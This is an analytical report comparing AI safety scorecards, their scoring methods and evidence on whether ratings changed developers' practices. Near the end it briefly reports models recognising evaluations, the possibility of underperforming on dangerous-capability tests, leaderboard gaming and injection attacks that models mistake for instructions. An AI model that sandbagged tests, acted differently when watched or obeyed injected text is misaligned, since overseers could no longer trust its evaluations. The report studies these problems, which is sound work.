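The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the widest range of practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The summer 2026 edition, its fourth, grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them
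- current harms (9): results on outside safety tests, along with privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4): the company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks
- existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers
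- information sharing (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary agreements it has joined and how it treats proposed regulation

Seven reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI policy, graded the domains closest to their expertise from A+ to F. They decided for themselves how much each indicator in a domain should count. The institute converted the letters into numbers on the American school scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3, a C is 2, a D is 1 and an F is 0, with about 0.3 added or subtracted for a plus or minus. It then averaged twice:

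domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

For example, if three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C for its safety framework, the domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.43, and this would count for a sixth of the overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
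|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades, which the institute rounds down in this table. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI's 0.65 is just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have a C+ (as it does in the report's text) and only Mistral would fail. The headline of eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) would then be false.

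Small differences in the overall scores mean little. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave a company a D+ instead of a D, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is far too large for one reviewer to close by changing a grade in one domain. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot work out how much the reviewers disagreed.

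The six domains count equally, so moving from a D to a B in information sharing adds 0.33 to a company's overall score, the same as moving from an F to a C in existential safety. That improvement in information sharing would move xAI from seventh place to fifth. Publishing more documents is probably much easier than working out how to control a system more capable than its makers, so a company that cared only about its score would publish documents first.

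The Future of Life Institute told reviewers to apply absolute standards rather than rank the companies. It set no quota for any grade, so all nine companies could have passed. But reviewers graded the companies from the same sheets, and some of the published feedback is comparative, such as the praise for Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers. Comparisons may have influenced the grades despite the instructions. Reviewers also received a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies tend to follow official standards while American ones publish voluntary commitments. This is roughly how raters adjust for hospitals with sicker patients, except that each reviewer had to decide how much allowance to make.

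The institute presents the results much more comparatively than its reviewers were told to grade them. Its first finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top", and its second is that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported who came first and who had moved. Fortune (2025) listed all eight companies in order when it covered the previous edition. A ranking can hide what an absolute grade shows, as it did for the English water companies. Z.ai ranked fifth in both editions, although its grade fell from D to D-.

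### Points for promises and disclosures

Other raters rely less on a panel's judgement by breaking the rating into many small questions. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks. In a December 2025 assessment, its researchers examined the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

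The rating is absolute, and a framework gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100% for each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion, 25% if it covers it partly and in little detail, and 75% if it covers it well with minor gaps. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

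The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. SaferAI chose a standard that reflects decades of practice in other industries, so low scores are not surprising for an industry as young as AI.

To show how much of the gap companies could close now, the researchers also calculated what they call a peer ceiling:

peer ceiling = weighted average of the best score that any company achieved on each criterion

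Suppose two companies are rated on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 50% and 10%, and the other scores 10% and 50%. Each averages 30%, but the peer ceiling is 50%, because a third company could score 50% on both criteria by copying the stronger half of each framework. For the 12 real companies, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median company's score.

The peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching the best result on every criterion, adds a comparison with peers to an absolute scale. It rises when any company sets a new best on any criterion, but this doesn't lower anyone's score. In governance the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying others. In risk analysis copying would achieve less, because the ceiling is only 39%. The ceiling also reflects only what companies already do. No company scored more than 10% for having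 a process to discover new kinds of risk, for example, so one that matched its best peers would still do almost nothing to discover them.

These figures predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so current scores may differ. SaferAI has also changed its method. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes an earlier version that graded companies out of five and considered all their public documents. The newer version considers only their frameworks.

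An absolute score means little to a reader who does not know the standard behind it. In an early scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind's safety policies 75% and Meta's 48%. SaferAI later gave the two companies 20% and 21%. Both the criteria and the documents had changed by then, so the lower scores do not show that the policies got worse.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that went into a model (34), the model itself (30) and its distribution and use (36). A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek,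 Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36.

This rating is also absolute, but it measures disclosure rather than safety. A company earns points for stating how much energy and water it used to train a model, though those figures don't show whether the model is dangerous. A company that described weak safeguards could also score higher than one that kept strong safeguards secret. The index is still useful for safety, because outsiders need information to check a company's claims.

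### Tests of the models themselves

A rater can avoid relying on companies' documents by testing their models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops standard tests for AI, does this with its AILuminate benchmark. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers send a model prompts from an imagined user who intends to do harm, and other AI models judge which responses break the rules. The prompts cover 12 types of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and invasion of privacy. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the exact questions, though developers can still train it on the same types of hazard.

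Every grade except the top one, which has a fixed limit, depends on a comparison with a reference model. MLCommons builds the reference from the two best performers among the small models it tested, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does). The table gives the rules and uses invented percentages to show how the cutoffs would move if the reference's share of rule-breaking responses fell from 2% to 1%.

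| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses break the rules | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | Under 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | More than one and a half times | Over 3% | Over 1.5% |
| Poor | More than three times | Over 6% | Over 3% |

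A model that breaks the rules in 0.8% of its responses would get Very Good under the first reference but only Good under the second, even though its behaviour had not changed. But if MLCommons keeps the same reference, its cut points work as fixed standards, like those for dialysis centres after the change to a baseline year. If the reference improved to 0.2%, half its share would be 0.1%, and any model that qualified for Very Good would also qualify for Excellent.

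MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts, so the questions may not resemble what real users ask. The test also covers only single exchanges, while a user might persuade a model to help with a harmful request over a long conversation. Results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors by the models that judge the responses.

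*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

### Why the scorecards disagree about the order

Only five companies have scores from both the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI. The table also includes the institute's grade for the safety frameworks domain, which covers nearly the same topics as SaferAI's rating.

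| Company | Institute's overall score | Institute's grade for safety frameworks | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two raters disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website that scored developers' safety practices, agreed with the institute and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The site was last updated in September 2025.

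SaferAI says the ratings differ because the raters measured different things. The institute and AI Lab Watch gave credit for published safety research and documents about particular models, while SaferAI considered only the commitments in the frameworks. Meta's framework describes concrete ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework more often describes what the company may do than what it will do.

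That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead when they graded the frameworks alone, using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on its evidence. The reviewers may have seen newer documents, since both companies had updated their frameworks by mid-2026. They may also have given the same evidence different weights.

SaferAI's scores for Google DeepMind and Meta are so close that the choice of weights can decide which company ranks higher. Google DeepMind leads on treating risks, by 27% to 20%, and Meta leads on analysing them, by 27% to 21%. If treatment counted for 40% of the score and the other three headings for 20% each, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, by 21.8% to 21.0%, without changing anything it does. A buyer should therefore treat the two companies as tied on SaferAI's scale.

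Both raters put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for one domain and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research for another. If SaferAI's criteria overlooked something important, the institute's grade for the first domain could overlook it too.

The scorecards also differ on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and alter. One indicator used by Wan and colleagues measures whether a company has released a model's weights. One of the institute's indicators measures whether a company prevents users from training a model further to remove its safeguards, which is much harder once the weights are public. Releasing the weights can therefore raise a company's score on the first scorecard and lower it on the second.

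Mistral, which releases its models' weights, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open developers and ignores the safety controls that customers can add. An older Mistral model with an output filter earned Very Good from AILuminate, which gives some support to the second point. The institute, which considered test results for newer models, gave Mistral an F in its current harms domain. Both grades may be fair, since a filter protects the users of a product that includes it but does nothing when someone runs the model without it. Openness does not explain Mistral's other low grades, because the company has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and neither would require it to keep its weights secret.

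### What companies get credit for

Apart from the direct tests, these scorecards mostly grade companies on what they write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its grades therefore depend heavily on the kind of self-reported measures that nursing homes and law schools have inflated. The grades can mislead even when the reports are accurate, because a company can describe its best practices and leave out the rest.

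Half of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain depend on whether a company has signed, submitted or endorsed something. These include answering the institute's own survey and supporting a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could meet several of these indicators without changing how it builds or tests its models, although reviewers were free to give them little weight.

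SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company can earn points for setting a threshold at which it will add safeguards, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company can also break the commitments in its framework. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

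Relying on documents can also make a company look worse than it is. A developer that keeps strong safeguards private will score badly with these raters unless they test its models. For instance, the institute could not assess how well companies protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose their security spending.

Some of the institute's evidence comes from outside the companies. For the current harms domain, reviewers had public records of serious incidents and results from four sets of independent safety tests. xAI's F in that domain partly reflects reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. One reviewer thought the domain did not fully represent current harm, since standard tests miss problems such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot or harming themselves.

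Outside testing of dangerous abilities is less independent than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their external testers, and that almost no company gives outsiders full independence to review its internal tests. A tester that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as the New York garages did. Payment does not prove a test was lenient, but it is a reason to ask whether the tester could publish a bad result.

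The raters have their own views and interests. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement. This matters most for existential safety, where the grade depends on what a reviewer considers a credible plan, and less for questions of fact, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. SaferAI ranked G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, third of the 12 with 24%, and discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. It published the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

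### When a company does not respond

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they often keep private, such as how they treat whistleblowers. The five that answered took the top five places. Replying earns credit, both as an indicator and through the practices a reply reveals. But companies with good practices also have more reason to reply, so the ranking doesn't prove that answering raised their grades. The credit for replying could account for the gap of only 0.01 between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

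The institute graded the silent companies on public information, and reviewers disagreed about what to do when there was little of it. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some thought there was not much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against staff. A lack of reports may mean that staff are well treated or that they are afraid to speak, so it should earn a company little credit.

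Wan and colleagues asked companies to prepare their own transparency reports. Six of the 13 they scored, including Anthropic and xAI, did not, so the researchers searched for the information themselves, with some help from AI agents. A missing disclosure earned no point. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which the researchers attribute largely to effort. The gap between IBM and Anthropic therefore partly reflects IBM's willingness to prepare a report.

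SaferAI gives no score to a company without a framework. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish one but had not done so by the time of the assessment, while Cohere kept its promise and came last. A company that expects a poor result might therefore prefer to publish nothing. A developer can also keep its model out of AILuminate's results by forbidding the test or asking MLCommons to omit the grade. MLCommons lists such models by name, including one from xAI and one from NVIDIA, but readers cannot tell whether they would have done badly.

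How a scorecard treats missing results affects whether weak suppliers have a reason to take part. In the first example, if the weakest of the five suppliers, with 62 points, withdraws and the buyer leaves it out, the average rises from 74.2 to 77.25 and the supplier with 70 points drops to last place. This rule, which SaferAI and MLCommons come close to following, lets a weak supplier protect its reputation by staying away. If the buyer records a zero instead, the average falls to 61.8 and the absent supplier stays last, so it does better to take part and accept its 62.

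## Have AI developers answered their ratings with safer practice?

AI developers publish more about safety than they did when the Future of Life Institute first graded them in December 2024, but laws and earlier promises explain much of that change. Four leading companies have since weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models become too dangerous. Ratings have led companies to disclose more, but it is much less certain that ratings have made their practices safer.

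The institute wants its grades to put companies' reputations at stake. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July 2026 that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he leads the organisation that publishes the grades. Outsiders can check the scores, the published documents and which companies answer the survey, but they cannot observe those discussions.

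### Grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, all of which also appear in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition described earlier. These are the companies' overall scores, on the scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
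|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average rose by 0.49 over the first three editions and then fell by 0.11. About two-thirds of the rise came between the first and second editions, when the institute also changed the test. It cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed part of the panel. It also rebuilt the transparency domain, removing Stanford's transparency index, moving lobbying elsewhere and adding questions such as whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models.

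Anthropic's grade in the rebuilt domain rose from D+ to A-. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so this added about 0.40 to its overall score, which rose by 0.51. Google DeepMind's grade in the same domain rose from D to B, which added about 0.33, but its overall score rose by only 0.21, so its other five domains must have got slightly worse on balance. These figures are approximate because the published letter grades are rounded, but they suggest that much of the early improvement came from new questions.

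The change from December 2025 to July 2026 is easier to interpret, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on serious incidents and military use. The three leaders' scores fell by 0.07 or less, Meta's rose by 0.22, and xAI's fell by 0.52. Some of the movement may still reflect who did the grading. DeepSeek, which joined in the second edition, went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47 within a year, and the grading panel changed both times.

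The grades for separate domains show little progress on the hardest problems. The best grade in existential safety was D+ in both the first and fourth editions. In risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in the latest edition. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company that had used human participants to test whether its flagship model would help people carry out a biological attack. A year later, they found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models they were grading.

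The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index has been even less steady, rising from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then falling to about 41 in December 2025. The fall does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored a different set of companies. Nor does the earlier rise prove that companies became more open, because the 2024 edition covered only developers that agreed to submit a report.

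That 2024 edition nevertheless contains the clearest evidence that a rating changed what AI developers do. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that companies disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each that they had never made public before. They did so during the rating process, in reports that the raters had requested. That request explains the disclosures much better than any law or summit deadline does.

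### Did companies follow the raters' advice?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed changes each company could make with fairly modest effort. It advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. Of the four, only Anthropic had done so by mid-2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had partly followed the advice, by sharing details in the survey or publishing related material such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Tegmark had already told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that Google's greater openness about its policy was an improvement.

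The rating may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, but the law was changing too. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A company that had to improve its procedures anyway may have found it easy to publish them. Journalists did more than raters to get OpenAI to publish its policy, which it did only after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff.

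A published policy also does not guarantee that a company treats critics well. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers found the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with their policies. The reviewers were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from disparaging the company.

Some companies also published safety frameworks after a rater advised it, but the advice was probably not the cause. Of the six companies in the first index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework by December 2024, when the index appeared. Meta and xAI each released a first version in February 2025. All six had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one before the Paris summit that month, and this deadline explains the timing better than the index does.

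The institute's advice had no visible effect on companies that lacked such a framework in July 2025. It told Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish one, and neither had done so a year later, although Z.ai had made the Seoul promise and answered every survey. The institute also asked all the companies for a first concrete plan, however imperfect, to control systems as capable as people. In 2026 its reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy.

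Companies that already had frameworks have expanded them, but the law is again a plausible cause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI assessment described earlier, sets out the new duties. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The Future of Life Institute itself noted that companies published and updated frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

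Such fines could also give companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. Raters might counteract this by giving vague promises lower scores, as SaferAI does, but only if companies care about their scores at least as much as the fines.

It is also hard to tell whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the American government, most of them in 2023. The researchers checked for 30 actions and gave a point for each one if they found adequate evidence of it in what the company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

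A zero may reflect secrecy rather than poor security, since most of the promises did not require a company to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the promises had changed what the companies did. The government had not set up a system to monitor the companies, and nobody had recorded what they would have done without the promises. The effect of ratings is uncertain for much the same reason.

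### Who answers the survey

Participation in the institute's survey has grown, though not steadily. Two of six companies gave substantial answers for the first index, three of seven for the second, five of eight for the third and five of nine for the fourth. The early growth may be partly because the institute cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition. Tegmark told Axios that the companies' participation "shows that they care". It shows at least that several companies think replying is worth their staff's time.

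The list of companies that reply has also changed. xAI answered the first three surveys and then stopped. Meta was the only American company not to answer the third, but it answered the fourth. In the fourth edition, Meta moved up the ranking and xAI moved down.

Losing the credit for answering can't explain much of the 0.52 drop in xAI's overall score. That credit is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted those ten equally, a full mark instead of zero would add only about 0.07. Not answering may have lowered xAI's score further by hiding good practices, but reviewers also criticised visible problems, including gaps in its tests for dangerous abilities and its lack of a clear decision-maker on safety. xAI's withdrawal could be a cause of its low score or another sign of weak interest in safety.

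A voluntary survey gives the rater no way to pressure a company that has stopped caring about its grade. Oliver also saw this danger with hospital managers.

### Weaker pledges to pause

A pledge to pause commits a developer to stop training or releasing a model if it becomes too dangerous for the safeguards in place. A company could lose its market position by keeping such a pledge, so it is a better test of commitment than a published policy. In the fourth edition of the index, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

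Other promises have become weaker too. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. By August it said only that it "may" notify them, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast automated AI research. In a later version it referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

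SaferAI lowered both companies' scores because of these changes. The weaker wording does not prove that either company's practice got worse, since a company may simplify a public document while improving its internal process. But neither company explained the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

Some of the newer clauses make a company's duties depend on its rivals. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may now consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and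 keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A promise of this kind is a comparative standard. Suppose safeguards can be measured from 0 to 10. Developers A and B have promised to stay at 10, while C has promised nothing and is at 6. If A and B have made a fixed promise, C's level makes no difference to them. Now suppose each adds a clause that lets it fall to one level above its weakest rival:

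required level = the lower of 10 and (weakest rival's level + 1)

A and B may now both drop to 7, or to 4 if C falls to 3. They would still rank above C and keep their promises, but how low they can go depends on C, which promised nothing.

These clauses only reduce a company's duties when a rival does less and, unlike the tournaments described earlier, offer no prize for being ahead. The comparison can therefore lower standards but gives companies no reason to raise them. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, because each company that lowers its own also lowers the baseline for the others. The institute's reviewers made the same criticism, calling the result an incentive for a collective race to the bottom.

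### Why the companies changed their promises

Developers defend these clauses by arguing that a company holding back alone may achieve little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If customers then switch to those competitors, the world is no safer. Google DeepMind has argued that strong safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

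Anthropic gave the fullest explanation in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said its thresholds had been harder to apply than expected, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed them. It added that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

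The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do, and would consider a delay mainly if it had a significant lead. In return, it promised regular risk reports on its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a published plan for improving its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's openness about its reasons with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

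Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a unilateral pause could hand the lead to a less careful company. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each new exception makes it more convincing to the rest. The argument also leaves out the example that a unilateral pledge set for other companies and governments. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

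The grades did little to discourage the change. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition where reviewers criticised the weaker pledge. They liked the framework's detailed definitions, risk levels and provisions for outside review, which apparently outweighed the loss of one important promise. Anthropic also stayed first overall, with a lead of 0.38. In the tournament model, too, a contestant that is safely ahead loses little by reducing its effort.

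In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow down or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the companies committed to going first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger or end a pause.

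### Gaming AI leaderboards and benchmarks

Ratings of AI models' capabilities influence sales and investment much more than safety grades do, and they show how developers behave when a score is valuable. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes.

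*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many unpublished versions of a model and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 would on average be about 20 points too high.

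The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. Companies can use such data to train models on the kinds of questions the site's visitors ask and the kinds of answers they like.

The ranking's owners replied that their policy on testing before release had been public and open to every developer, and that the researchers' simulations misrepresented how the ranking worked. They also defended private tests as a way for companies to find out which version people prefer. The researchers also had a stake in the dispute, since several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

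Choosing the version users prefer is a real improvement if the company then releases that version. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place in the ranking for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. The ranking's owners said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from companies. They changed their rules and tested the public version, which came 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions.

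Absolute scores also have problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. In February 2026 OpenAI, which helped create the set, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmer's solution can pass a faulty test that may reject other correct solutions.

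None of this requires deliberate cheating, because the problems and their solutions were on public websites and companies train their models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it had an interest in how people judged the results, but it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of progress in coding.

These cases are most relevant to safety scores that come from testing models. A company could submit an unusually cautious version of its model to a safety test and sell another, or train on publicly available safety questions. MLCommons uses private prompts, which make it harder to train for the test. In tests of dangerous abilities, a company benefits if its model appears less capable, so it may not try very hard to get the model's best performance. This is why the Future of Life Institute asks how companies draw out dangerous abilities when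 they test for them.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

The leaderboard cases are less relevant to grades based on company documents, because those grades involve no test that a developer could train for. Safety grades also bring in less money than capability rankings, so developers are probably less tempted to game them for now. The temptation would grow if customers, insurers or regulators began to rely on safety grades.

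### How much the ratings can explain

The ratings were the main reason companies gave information directly to the raters, such as survey answers and the new disclosures in the 2024 transparency reports. They probably had some influence on Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy and on Meta's decision to answer the survey. The case that they led to new and fuller safety frameworks is weaker, because those frameworks closely followed legal and diplomatic deadlines. No published evidence connects an improvement in model safety to a safety scorecard.

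The ratings may have helped even without evidence linking them to safer practice. Companies may have become more careful in ways that outsiders cannot see, and the pledges might have weakened even faster if nobody had graded them. Competition also intensified over the same period, which could have hidden a modest benefit.

Researchers lack a good comparison group. SaferAI has scored the frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies that the institute does not grade. If the graded companies improved their frameworks more than these did, the index would be a more plausible cause of the improvement. The comparison would be imperfect because the institute selects companies mainly for the strength of their models, and those companies also attract the most attention from the press and regulators. SaferAI's own scores could also influence both groups.

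Researchers also lack a consistent measure of results. Only three of the institute's tests of model behaviour appear in both the July 2025 and the July 2026 editions, and the models changed in between. Interviews with staff could show whether managers discussed a grade before changing a policy. Similar interviews revealed how law schools responded to their ranking.

Mistral first entered the index in 2026, in last place. If it soon publishes a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, researchers will have to work out whether it was responding to the grade, the promise it made in Seoul or the European rules.

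## How should a safety scorecard for AI developers combine ranks and fixed standards?

A good scorecard would apply the same minimum standards to every AI developer and rank developers only where the evidence can distinguish them. Ranking alone suits this industry poorly, and readers would learn little about most of the companies from just a pass mark.

### How well the industry suits a ranking

Ranking draws the most effort from large groups of closely matched rivals, but AI developers are few and unequal. The summer 2026 index covers only nine, and Google DeepMind in third place is 0.69 ahead of Meta in fourth. Meta is unlikely to close that gap within a year, so the ranking gives both companies little reason to improve. The field may grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have been trained with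 more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for three American state laws, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But many of those models will come from the same few companies.

The pace of change is a better reason to rank. Attackers keep finding new ways to misuse models, which can lower every developer's results at once. Comparing developers removes the shared part of that drop. Zico Kolter of the AI safety company Gray Swan warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A developer could fail a fixed standard because of such attacks without having relaxed its safeguards. But a new attack may work much better on one company's models than on another's, and a comparison doesn't remove that difference.

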